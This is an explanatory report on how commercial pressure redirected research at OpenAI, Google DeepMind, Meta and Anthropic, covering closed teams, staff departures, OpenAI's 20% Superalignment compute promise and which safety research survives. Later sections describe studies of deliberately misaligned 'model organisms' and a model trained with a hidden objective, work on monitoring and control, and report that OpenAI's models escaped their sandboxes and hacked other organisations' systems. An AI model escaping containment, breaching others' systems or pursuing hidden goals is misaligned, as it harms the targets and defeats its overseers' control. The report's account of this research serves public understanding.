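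The plan to use video models for robotics was also short-lived. OpenAI had been rebuilding its robotics team since 2024, and around the start of June 2026 Altman publicly launched it as OpenAI Robotics, with 19 job openings. In November the company disbanded the team. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, found the stand OpenAI had booked at a robotics conference that week empty, and reported that the researchers had joined the main research team under Chen, while the hardware and applied robotics staff had moved to the products organisation under Brockman.

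OpenAI called the change a way to speed up robotics. Its spokesperson told Shao that researchers had expected at the start of the year to build on models such as Sora, but that general models such as GPT-6 Astra had since proved able to control robots directly. Outside results support this. According to *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026), the chipmaker Nvidia reported in October that GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on a set of robot tasks called RoboLab-120, beating a program built specifically for robots. It used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to reach that score, and scored 66.3% without it.

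OpenAI also had a financial motive. It reportedly made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and was seeking new funding and preparing for a possible stock-market listing in early 2027. Other companies drew a different conclusion about robotics over the same months. The robot maker Figure, OpenAI's former partner, planned to use up to 100,000 chips to train its models, and some people in the industry told reporters that a general model can't replace one made for robots.

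OpenAI has redirected its robotics research more than closed it, since the researchers stayed and Altman still hopes to show a humanoid robot in 2027. But the robotics researchers now report to the same executive as the language-model researchers and no longer have their own team to defend their share of the chips. Outsiders will also find the work harder to follow. When 宋 wrote about the closure, OpenAI's website was still advertising robotics jobs at up to $485,000 a year.

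## How did research change at Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic?

OpenAI funds its research with investors' money and sales of its models, so its executives have to weigh each experiment against the needs of paying customers. Google and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising, which should let them wait longer for research results. Anthropic has the same sources of funding as OpenAI, but it started with far fewer research subjects to drop.

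### Google builds a lab around Gemini

When Google merged DeepMind with the Brain team in 2023, its leaders already planned to build a family of models. Jeff Dean became Google's chief scientist and took charge of its most important AI projects. Pichai and Hassabis told staff that the first would be "a series of powerful, multimodal AI models". These models, which handle images and sound as well as text, became Gemini.

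A year later Google moved the remaining teams that built large models from Google Research into Google DeepMind. Pichai wrote in *Building for our AI future* that this would concentrate "compute-intensive model building in one place". Google Research kept computing systems (including quantum computers), the foundations of machine learning, and applied science. Much of that work needs fewer AI chips, and the split gave it separate managers and partly removed it from the competition for Gemini's compute.

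In October 2024, the Gemini app team also joined Google DeepMind. Google's *The AI opportunity* gave faster deployment and better user feedback as reasons. The move made the lab responsible for a consumer product as well as the underlying model.

Demis Hassabis gave up daily control of Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026 and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had helped lead DeepMind's work on Atari games, took over Gemini, frontier research and the app, and reports to Pichai, according to 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026). He told staff that his "primary focus" was a clear path to delivering the Gemini roadmap, as quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Google said the lab would keep its research autonomy, but the executive who decides on exploratory research is now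 also responsible for Gemini's progress.

The change came during a summer when Google missed its June release date for Gemini 3.5 Pro and then another in July. Nolan (2026) spoke to three current employees and one former employee for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. One engineer said that Google had been busy protecting its search traffic and competing with ChatGPT while rivals improved at coding.

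The engineers thought Google had been too slow to concentrate on coding, which is almost the opposite of the complaint at OpenAI. Even so, Google's main business had steered its research, much as the copier business shaped what Xerox did with PARC's inventions. Google then formed a "Code Strike" team to catch up, and coding became a major focus.

The delays ended in the autumn. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*) and announced Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*). The research firm SemiAnalysis, which had said that Gemini was falling behind, apologised publicly. The Chinese article *给 Gemini 道歉，请自觉排队* (ifanr, 2026) looks for the causes of the recovery in the lab's reorganisation, its allocation of compute and its years of earlier research. If the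 reorganisation did help, Google's managers have good reason to concentrate people and chips on Gemini again the next time it falls behind.

### What the departures measure

Several of Google DeepMind's best-known researchers left during 2026. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI in June. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Dean left in August to start a research company with Google as a founding investor.

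Zeki Data, a British firm, used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies, leaving out managers, interns and non-technical staff. Nolan (2026) reported the results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two per departure. In 2025, Meta hired 3 per departure, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22.

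A fast-growing company will have a high ratio of arrivals to departures even if its staff are no happier than anyone else's. If every lab loses 10% of its staff each year, for example, the ratio is the growth rate plus 10%, divided by 10%.

| | Annual growth in research and engineering staff | Ratio if 10% leave each year | Ratio Zeki found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 3.7 | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
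| OpenAI | 97% | 10.7 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Anthropic | 152% | 16.2 | 22 (2025) |

Growth alone would therefore put Google DeepMind far behind Anthropic. Its actual ratio is lower than the one predicted in the table, so it may be losing more than a tenth of these staff a year, or its hiring may have slowed recently. The comparison is rough because the growth rates are averages over several years.

The first and last figures in DeepMind's own trend are also unreliable. Brain's staff joined the lab in the second quarter of 2023, and if Zeki counted any of them as hires, the starting ratio is too high. The last quarter was half over when Zeki compiled the data. DeepMind's share of the hires Zeki tracked in Europe, the Middle East and Africa is stronger evidence of decline. It fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26.

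Zeki also reported that DeepMind had a net loss of expertise in language and multimodal models, because 19.2% of the people who left over the past year specialised in them, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. The number of these specialists probably still rose, because two people joined for every one who left. At that rate, 100 leavers would include about 19 specialists and 200 joiners about 31, a gain of 12. By the same comparison of shares, DeepMind gained expertise in robotics and in machine learning for science, the opposite of what we would expect from a lab giving up everything except its chatbot.

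People had many reasons to leave DeepMind. Some who spoke to Nolan thought that Gemini had displaced the open-ended science DeepMind was known for, and one former engineer said that anyone hired before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab". They also mentioned low morale, large pay offers, and shares in OpenAI and Anthropic that might rise sharply in value when those companies went public. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned over Google's contract with the US Department of Defense. Zeki's researchers suspect that DeepMind's stricter rules on publishing made it less attractive, but Zeki's figures can't separate that effect from the others.

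Of those who left DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Barret Zoph left OpenAI for Google DeepMind to work on reinforcement learning and the later stages of training, according to *被开除的Thinking Machines CTO，又离开OpenAI回谷歌了* (机器之心, 2026). Luke Metz rejoined OpenAI earlier in the year and then moved to Meta, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). The range of research in the field hardly changes when a language-model researcher moves between frontier labs. It changes more when a biologist's colleagues start writing code for a chatbot, but departure counts don't include such changes.

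### Did Google's money protect AlphaFold?

DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, according to its accounts, and Alphabet waived a £1.1 billion debt that year. Few start-ups could have survived such a loss. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 dominated a blind test in which programs predict protein structures that scientists have measured but not yet released. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* draws on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis to argue that Google's cash gave the lab's scientists the freedom to pursue such research.

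DeepMind's founders had less confidence in Google at the time. Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman spent three years trying to make the lab independent again, and the investor Reid Hoffman pledged $1 billion to help. At DeepMind's 2019 rate of losses, the money would have lasted less than two years.

By July 2026 Google DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. Most of the original authors had moved to projects on Gemini, enzyme design, genomics or nuclear fusion, or to Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, which summarises a Financial Times report, calls this a sharp turn away from the strategy that made the lab famous. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science research, said that each project had pursued a concrete goal for nine years, but "the strategy has evolved". The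 lab now also builds general systems based on Gemini to help scientists and eventually automate parts of their work.

Outside biologists were calmer. John Moult, who co-founded the blind test, said DeepMind had chosen a problem with a clear endpoint and reached it. Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School asked in Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" Other groups had already built their own versions of AlphaFold, and its database remained open. DeepMind said many of the moves were more than a year old.

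Moult pointed out that researchers still struggle to predict how proteins change shape as they work and how molecules will bind to them. Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away had reportedly caused friction inside Google because it brought prestige but little revenue. But some of the researchers moved to other science, so AlphaFold's success explains the team's break-up better than a retreat from biology does.

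The number of AlphaFold authors who left is fairly ordinary, though it looks alarming. The Financial Times found that nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind staff who wrote the original AlphaFold papers had gone. Zeki found that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors had left. The counts may differ partly because the two sources treated moves to Isomorphic differently. The paper appeared in 2021, so even Zeki's count means the group lost about 11% of its members a year.

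Jumper's case is better evidence of commercial pressure. Before leaving for Anthropic, he and another AlphaFold author, Jonas Adler, had moved to the Code Strike team. Google had reassigned a leading expert on protein structure to help it catch up on a coding product, though it isn't publicly known whether he asked for the move.

AlphaFold shows that, before ChatGPT, Google could fund a long scientific project. To show that it still can, Google DeepMind would need to start another one that doesn't depend on Gemini and keep funding it through a year like 2026. Its work on fusion and genomics may qualify. Google DeepMind's *Gemini* page also lists models for video, music, robots and virtual worlds, but it doesn't give their budgets.

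### Meta's research group loses its independence

In 2013, Mark Zuckerberg hired Yann LeCun, a former Bell Labs researcher, to start a research group at Facebook. The group, which became known as FAIR, aimed to advance AI through open research and to understand the nature of intelligence. It published widely and gave away its software, including PyTorch, which researchers across the field use to build neural networks. For most of FAIR's first decade, few of its projects had to serve a product.

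FAIR's researchers also built the first Llama language model, released in February 2023. That month Zuckerberg set up a separate product group for generative AI, and some of FAIR's people moved there. Meta's total research on language models grew, but FAIR lost some of the people who knew most about the fastest-moving part of the field.

Meta laid off its protein-folding team in spring 2023, during company-wide cuts. The team of about a dozen people had trained a language model on protein sequences and used it to predict the structures of more than 600 million proteins, many from microbes that scientists had barely studied. The technique was close to Meta's other AI research, but Meta had no business that could use the results. Google had kept its much larger protein team and created Isomorphic Labs to discover drugs.

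A larger change followed in 2025, after Llama 4 disappointed users. Zuckerberg paid $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new organisation called Meta Superintelligence Labs. According to *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026), Meta's chief financial officer warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". A bet this large can make even a company that earns tens of billions of dollars a year from advertising impatient for results.

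In August 2025 FAIR became one of four groups in the new organisation. Wang wanted another of the groups, TBD Lab, to use FAIR's ideas in the large models it was training. FAIR's researchers kept their jobs and their group's name, but Meta now valued a project more if it improved one of the company's language models, which is redirection in the sense used earlier.

Two months later Meta cut about 600 jobs across FAIR, the AI product teams and AI infrastructure, but spared TBD Lab. Meta encouraged the people affected to apply for other jobs at the company, so some may have transferred instead of leaving. The cuts also included product teams, so they are a poor measure of how much research Meta gave up. But Meta was still hiring for TBD Lab at very high salaries, so it had money for researchers but wanted different ones.

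LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to found a company that would build models that learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video. He said he was pursuing this research elsewhere because many of its uses fell outside Meta's business, though some overlapped with it. In January 2026 he told the Financial Times that staying had also become politically difficult, because he believed language models were a dead end on the way to superintelligence and Meta had hired people committed to them. LeCun now had a financial interest in a rival approach, but he had made the same scientific argument for years before founding the company. His commercial reason for leaving also closely matches Nelson's argument about firms with few lines of business.

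LeCun told MIT Technology Review that Meta had let FAIR's robotics group go, which he considered a strategic mistake. He thought FAIR had succeeded at research but Meta had been less good at turning the results into products. Zuckerberg could reply that this was a reason to move researchers closer to the people who build products.

FAIR's work is still in use. In July 2026 Meta's *Reimagining Independence* described how the University of Pittsburgh uses SAM and DINO, two families of image models that FAIR created, in robots that assist disabled people. But SAM first appeared in 2023 and DINO in 2021, so their use is weak evidence of how many people still do such research. Meta's direction is easier to see. FAIR began by asking what intelligence is, whereas the computer scientist Dawn Song, whom Meta appointed as vice-president of AI research in June, described the next frontier as agents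 that are "economically valuable" (Hale, 2026, *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*).

### Anthropic starts narrow and adds subjects

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 to study the safety of large language models, which they believed required building such models themselves. Anthropic had no robotics team or game-playing program to close. Its early papers were about training a model to be helpful and harmless, and about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network.

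Anthropic added research subjects as it grew. By early 2025 its sales were running at about $1 billion a year, and that February it launched an economic index, which uses anonymised conversations to track the kinds of work people do with Claude. In April it announced research on model welfare, the question of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. It had hired a researcher for this in 2024. In October 2025 it began offering Claude for the life sciences, and in 2026 it launched Claude Science, which serves biologists and drug developers.

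Anthropic also reportedly paid $400 million in stock in April 2026 for Coefficient Bio, a start-up with fewer than ten employees, according to The Executive Brief's *John Jumper exits Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life-science division, has said he wants a meaningful share of the world's life-science work to run on Claude. Jumper, Adler and a third AlphaFold author, Alexander Pritzel, then joined Anthropic.

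Anthropic's history is evidence against the simplest claim about commerce, that a lab studies fewer subjects as its business grows. Revenue made the new subjects cheap relative to Anthropic's budget. One-thousandth of its compute spending in late 2026 is about $40 million a year, nearly a tenth of its total spending on compute and infrastructure in 2023. A lab growing this fast can start a new line of research without cutting an existing one.

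The new subjects stay close to Claude, though for different reasons. Biology could bring in customers, so it shows how commerce can widen research as a company enters new markets. The economic index depends on records of how people use Claude, which no university has. Model welfare has no obvious buyer, so it is the best evidence that Anthropic will fund research on its own merits, but it is also the cheapest of the three.

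Measures of diversity that account for the distance between subjects would change little. Suppose Anthropic once spent everything on language models and now spends 10% on a related subject at a distance of 0.3. Its Rao–Stirling diversity would rise from 0 to only 0.05, compared with 0.18 if the new subject were unrelated. These shares are invented because Anthropic doesn't publish the real ones, but they show how a lab can add subjects every year and remain very concentrated.

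Anthropic also hasn't had to choose whether to keep a line of research, as OpenAI did with robotics and Meta did with proteins. Its revenue has kept growing since its newer research began. If its sales were flat for a year, or a rival's model took its coding customers, its response would show which of these subjects its managers consider essential.

### What each source of money protects

Google has protected more exploratory research than Meta, although both have large advertising profits and founders with enough votes to overrule other shareholders. This suggests that secure income is not enough to protect such research. The most likely reason for the difference is Google's wider range of businesses, including cloud computing and drug discovery, where a displaced biologist could find other work. Leadership matters too, since Hassabis cared about biology and ran Google DeepMind for years,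 while the founder of Meta's FAIR lab lost influence when Zuckerberg brought in new leaders.

Meta does fund some very long-term work. Reality Labs, its division for virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, lost $17.7 billion in 2024. A dozen protein researchers would have cost a tiny fraction of that. Meta seems to use its advertising money to protect whatever its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, believes in, but only for as long as he believes in it. His interest shifted from open research to a race for superintelligence, and FAIR had no customers or outside owners to defend it.

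As a parent company, Google has protected research subjects better than teams or their independence. AlphaFold's researchers could move to fusion or genomics without leaving Alphabet, but Google could also move them to coding when Gemini fell behind.

Anthropic protects research on its own model, including work that may embarrass the company or that it can't sell. Customers and safety researchers both want to know how Claude behaves, so the business and the founders' original purpose support much of the same work. Neither gives Anthropic a reason to fund research on a robot hand trained without a language model, or on LeCun's alternative to language models. Google could still afford such research, but it now has to find people who would rather do it than work on Gemini.

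## What became of OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power?

A lab can protect exploratory research from the competition for chips by promising it computing power in advance. In July 2023, seven months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI made such a promise to researchers studying how to control AI much smarter than people. It disbanded their team in May 2024, and people still disagree about what it had promised.

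### A fifth of what?

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced the Superalignment team, which they would lead, in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They wrote that OpenAI would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years to superintelligence alignment, which means getting AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intent. They called the team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute". The team's work, they said, was in addition to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT.

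The words "secured to date" tie the promise to the compute OpenAI had in mid-2023, which matters a great deal because the company is growing so fast. Suppose it has 100 units of compute in the first year and triples that amount every year, to 300, 900 and then 2,700. The total over four years is 4,000 units, and the promise could mean at least three things.

| Reading of the promise | Units over four years | Share of all compute |
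|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the first year's compute, spread over four years | 20 | 0.5% |
| A fifth of the chips the company had in the first year, for four years | 80 | 2% |
| A fifth of every year's compute | 800 | 20% |

The largest amount is forty times the smallest.

OpenAI's actual growth was close to this example. Its compute rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, according to figures from its finance chief, Sarah Friar, in The American Bazaar. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 2025 figure. The promise may have been somewhat larger, because "secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

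Many people took the promise to mean 20% of all OpenAI's computing power. The South China Morning Post reported it that way, and Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, described it the same way to his listeners. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike limited it to compute "secured so far" and gave the deadline as mid-2027. But in a post quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), he wrote only that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

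The largest version of the promise was never very plausible, because a fifth of the $6.8 billion that Epoch AI thinks OpenAI spent on compute in 2024 is nearly $1.4 billion, or more than $50 million for each of the roughly 25 people on the team at the end. Even the smallest version was a lot of money for such a small group. OpenAI's compute cost very roughly $9 billion per gigawatt in 2025, so 0.04 gigawatts for a year would cost about $360 million.

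### Ten months of Superalignment

The team's plan depended on compute because Sutskever and Leike wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a vast scale. Before they could trust such a system, they had to find ways for AI to help people judge work that is too difficult for them to check alone. They also planned to search models automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs in their internal workings. They would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their tests detected the misalignment.

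In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. But a shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas, Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024. Half a dozen people familiar with its work all told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of even the smaller base, the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Executives kept refusing the team's requests for more.

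OpenAI had never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. One source said the promise could have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. A team leader who doesn't know which schedule to expect can't plan a large experiment, or show that the company has fallen behind on its promise.

Leike announced his resignation on 17 May 2024, days after Sutskever's. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, quote his explanation that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point". He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", that his team had sometimes struggled for compute in recent months, and that its research was getting harder to do. OpenAI then told the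 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other parts of the company.

Leike blamed the shortage on products, but a power struggle probably also contributed. In November 2023 Sutskever, then a member of OpenAI's board, voted to fire Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. His absence left the team without anyone influential enough to win an argument over chips, and five of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after this.

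One source disagreed, saying the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If so, the fight over Altman can't have been the original cause, and the executives more likely preferred to use scarce chips elsewhere. Both accounts could be right, since a team already short of chips would have suffered more than most from losing its best advocate. Neither account confirms the suggestion in Leike's remark that the chips went to products. They could instead have gone to research on more capable models.

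Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. They were close to the team and had reason to sympathise with it, but they agreed about the size of the shortfall even though they disagreed about its history, which makes their account more credible. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman had already answered Leike in public, thanking him and arguing for rigorous testing of each new model. Kahn took this to mean that they would put much less emphasis on theoretical work on how to control future models.

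### The answer to the senators

In July 2024, five US senators led by Brian Schatz wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources "to research on AI safety" (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, the actual percentage. Their letter left out the original promise's phrase "secured to date", which made the commitment larger, but it also replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety in general, which made the commitment easier to keep.

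OpenAI replied within two weeks. It said that its pledge to AI safety covered several years and amounted to at least a fifth of the computing power it had secured. It added that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and that it was still upholding it. Altman posted the same explanation online. OpenAI didn't say how much of that compute it had used so far.

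Critics accused OpenAI of rewriting its promise, because most people had assumed that the compute was for the Superalignment team. The company has a point about the team, since it wrote in 2023 that many teams would contribute. But it had promised the compute to superintelligence alignment and had described the safety of current models as separate work. Under the version it gave the senators, a project to stop ChatGPT from giving harmful medical advice could count toward the 20%.

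The wider definition could make the promise almost meaningless. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's advanced models for dangerous behaviour during training and testing takes roughly 20% as much compute as running them, a figure unrelated to the 20% in the promise. In the example above, 100 units of this activity would be less than 4% of the company's compute in the fourth year, and monitoring it would use 20 units, enough to fulfil the smallest version of the promise. OpenAI could therefore meet its commitment by monitoring models it was training anyway, without doing any research on how to control AI smarter than people.

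### Did OpenAI break its promise?

Nobody outside OpenAI can show that it broke the promise as worded. The four years end in July 2027, and OpenAI never said how much compute it would provide by any earlier date. It could also now make up any shortfall easily, since the smallest version of the promise amounts to about eight days of its 2025 capacity and the middle version to about a month. If teams across OpenAI have worked on superintelligence alignment since 2023, they may already have used that much.

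OpenAI broke the spirit of the promise. It announced the compute and the team in the same sentence, while asking researchers to join. People who accepted could reasonably expect to get a large part of the compute, or at least to learn when it would arrive. There is no sign that executives refused the team's requests because other groups needed the chips for superintelligence alignment.

A later investigation by The New Yorker found that the team had received only 1–2% of compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety*. If that means 1–2% of everything OpenAI used in the team's first year, it equals one or two units in the example, when an even schedule for the smallest version would have required five. The figure matches the slowest schedule that Kahn's source mentioned, with most of the compute in the fourth year, but the team did not last that long.

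OpenAI's leaders have since returned to the team's main idea. In September 2026, the company's chief scientist described a plan to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment (Pachocki, 2026, *An Alien Mind*). He considered this work so urgent that OpenAI had chosen not to put extra effort into improving its models at mathematical research. He also wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had hoped to solve the core technical problems by July 2027.

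Words like these are poor evidence of how much compute the work receives, and neither Pachocki's essay nor OpenAI's August account of its new safeguards includes a figure for alignment research. OpenAI was still citing the 20% commitment in a safety document in May 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies. The site noted that the document did not define the compute, specify a period or provide any way to verify the commitment.

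### How to make such a promise checkable

Many of the labs' other safety commitments concern procedures. Anthropic, for example, lists commitments on evaluating its models' capabilities, protecting their weights and responding to safety incidents. Outsiders can at least read the procedures and ask whether the company followed them in a particular case, but they can't see how it divides its computing power.

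The organisations that grade AI companies on safety also can't verify whether a company delivered the compute it promised. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a report by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, in which seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The reviewers relied largely on public information and a survey that four of the companies didn't answer. Reviewers working this way can credit a company for announcing a share of compute, but they can't tell whether the researchers received it.

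A company that wanted others to be able to check its promise would have to settle five matters in advance.

| | OpenAI in July 2023 | A checkable alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Compute "secured to date", with no amount | All compute used for research and training |
| Period | Four years | Four years, with exact dates |
| Eligible work | Superintelligence alignment, by many teams | Research on controlling future models, excluding routine monitoring and product safety |
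| Schedule | None | At least 5% in every quarter |
| Auditor | None | An outside body that sees the records of chip use and publishes the share every year |

The 5% is only an example. In the illustration, it would provide 200 units over four years if the company used all its compute for research and training. That is ten times the smallest version of OpenAI's promise and a quarter of the largest.

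A pledge set as a share of current compute grows with the company, whereas a fixed amount soon becomes trivial. Excluding the compute that serves customers prevents a jump in sales from giving researchers more chips than they can use, but it also gives the company a reason to classify borderline work as serving customers. The auditor should count calculations instead of hours of chip time, or the company could meet its target with its oldest and slowest chips.

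A quarterly minimum would stop a company from delaying all the compute until the last year. A new team may need time to hire people and design experiments, so the minimum could start at 1% and rise. The company should also state who gets the remaining compute if it disbands the team. OpenAI had no such rule, so the researchers who moved to other teams there had no claim to the compute their old team never received.

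Eligible work is the hardest of the five to define. Pachocki wrote that progress on alignment has generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress". His examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which was also key to building the early AI assistants. A lab could honestly describe much of the training behind a chatbot as alignment research. It could avoid some disputes about what counts by promising that a named head of research will decide how to use the compute without asking the executives. That person might still choose bad projects, but nobody could refuse the team compute in order to use the chips for a product.

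Other agreements can also undermine a promise. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes The New Yorker's account of a dispute over OpenAI's charter. The charter promised that if a safety-minded rival came close to building artificial general intelligence, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and later a founder of Anthropic, made keeping this clause his first safety demand during the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft. Altman agreed, but Amodei then found that the deal would let Microsoft block any merger. Altman doesn't remember the confrontation that followed. A contract that guarantees chips to customers could weaken a compute promise in the same way, so the company would need to say which commitment comes first.

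OpenAI already keeps some of the records an auditor would need. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes a chart OpenAI published showing how it divided its chips among types of model. In the week after the company tightened security in August 2026, the allocation to its Astra models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. Sorting chip use by research purpose would take more judgement, but a company that can track chip use this closely by model should be able to track it by team.

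OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, introduces four outside organisations that will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. They can publish their findings, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays. Researchers at the AI policy group GovAI have studied how independent reviewers could check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Either kind of reviewer could also check a promise about compute if the company shared its allocation records. They would need to publish only the percentage allocated each year, which would reveal very little to rivals about which research was working.

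## Which kinds of safety research do the labs keep, and which do they drop?

The Superalignment team studied AI systems that didn't exist yet, so none of OpenAI's products depended on its results. Some other safety research has more commercial value. Training a model to follow instructions makes it a better product as well as a safer one, and testing a model before release helps the lab satisfy regulators and business customers. By contrast, research on how chatbots affect users and society mostly benefits the public, and a worrying result could help someone sue the company. Theory about controlling future systems may not bring in money for years, if ever.

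If commercial value decides which safety research survives, we would expect labs to keep their work on instruction-following and testing, and to cut back on social effects and theory. But the commercial value of a line of research can change. Researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety technique, for example, and it later made chatbots much more helpful.

### Eighty papers from three labs

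In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by approach and predicted which approaches would grow, based on how each would affect a company's reputation, its ability to meet regulations and the usefulness of its products.

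| Approach | Papers | What a company might gain or lose | Forecast in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | More helpful chatbots, fewer offensive answers | Stays well studied |
| Interpretability | 19 | Talented recruits, insight into building better models | Stays well studied |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Sales in fields that need reliability | Stays well studied |
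| Safety tests | 9 | Evidence for regulators and the public | Stays well studied |
| Limiting AI systems' tendency to seek power | 3 | Possibly less useful agents | Some growth |
| Honesty | 3 | More dependable answers | Some growth |
| Safety by design (alternatives to deep learning) | 2 | Little in the near future | Stays neglected |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 2 | Easier compliance with privacy law | Some growth |
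| "Model organisms" (simple models built to misbehave) | 1 | Alarming publicity, possible liability | Stays neglected |
| Safety when many AI systems interact | 0 | Little credit or blame, since responsibility is unclear | Stays neglected |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 | Safer use of models it can't fully trust | Some growth |

Human feedback, interpretability, robustness and safety tests accounted for 69 of the 80 papers, or 86%. If each paper counts equally, the concentration index is 0.24, about what it would be if the papers were split evenly among four of the eleven possible lines of research.

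The number of papers in each area broadly tracks its commercial value, but interpretability is an exception. Customers rarely notice it and its economic benefits are indirect, yet it had the second-most papers. Anthropic wrote about two-thirds of them, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain this. Papers on control were lacking because the idea was new. The only paper Delaney and colleagues knew of that used the term in this sense came from researchers outside the three labs.

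Research on model organisms is the clearest example of work that labs have a commercial reason to avoid. A company that builds a deceptive model to study it produces evidence that its products could be dangerous. Legislators might respond with new rules, and after an accident a court could more easily find that the company had known about the risk.

These counts measure published papers, which may not reflect how the labs use their staff and compute. Labs have good reason to keep some robustness research secret, since attackers could use it. The search also missed some relevant work, including Melting Pot, a set of tests that DeepMind built to study cooperation among AI systems. Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out research on systems already in use, so we can't tell from their study whether the labs neglected effects on users.

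### How the forecasts turned out

Research on model organisms is no longer neglected. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic described training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams of researchers to identify it, which three of them did. Delaney and colleagues had said this was possible, because Anthropic's researchers pioneered the approach and might continue it despite the incentives.

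Work on AI control has grown, as they expected. OpenAI now monitors its advanced models during training and testing. In November 2026 it introduced Control Room, which its *Safety* page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads.

Both subjects became more urgent as models improved. In 2024 the danger of a model working against its developer was mostly hypothetical. By August 2026, OpenAI's most powerful models had escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and hacked other organisations' systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Few customers would trust an agent that might hack their systems. Delaney and colleagues had predicted that companies would study power-seeking more once their models were capable of it.

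Commercial pressure can lead labs to support research that once looked speculative, but usually only after the danger it addresses has appeared in a current model.

### Nine thousand papers from companies and universities

A second study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), examines research on what happens after AI systems are released. It compares generative AI papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, dating from January 2020 to March 2025. With the help of an AI model, the researchers identified 1,178 of the 9,439 papers as work on safety and reliability.

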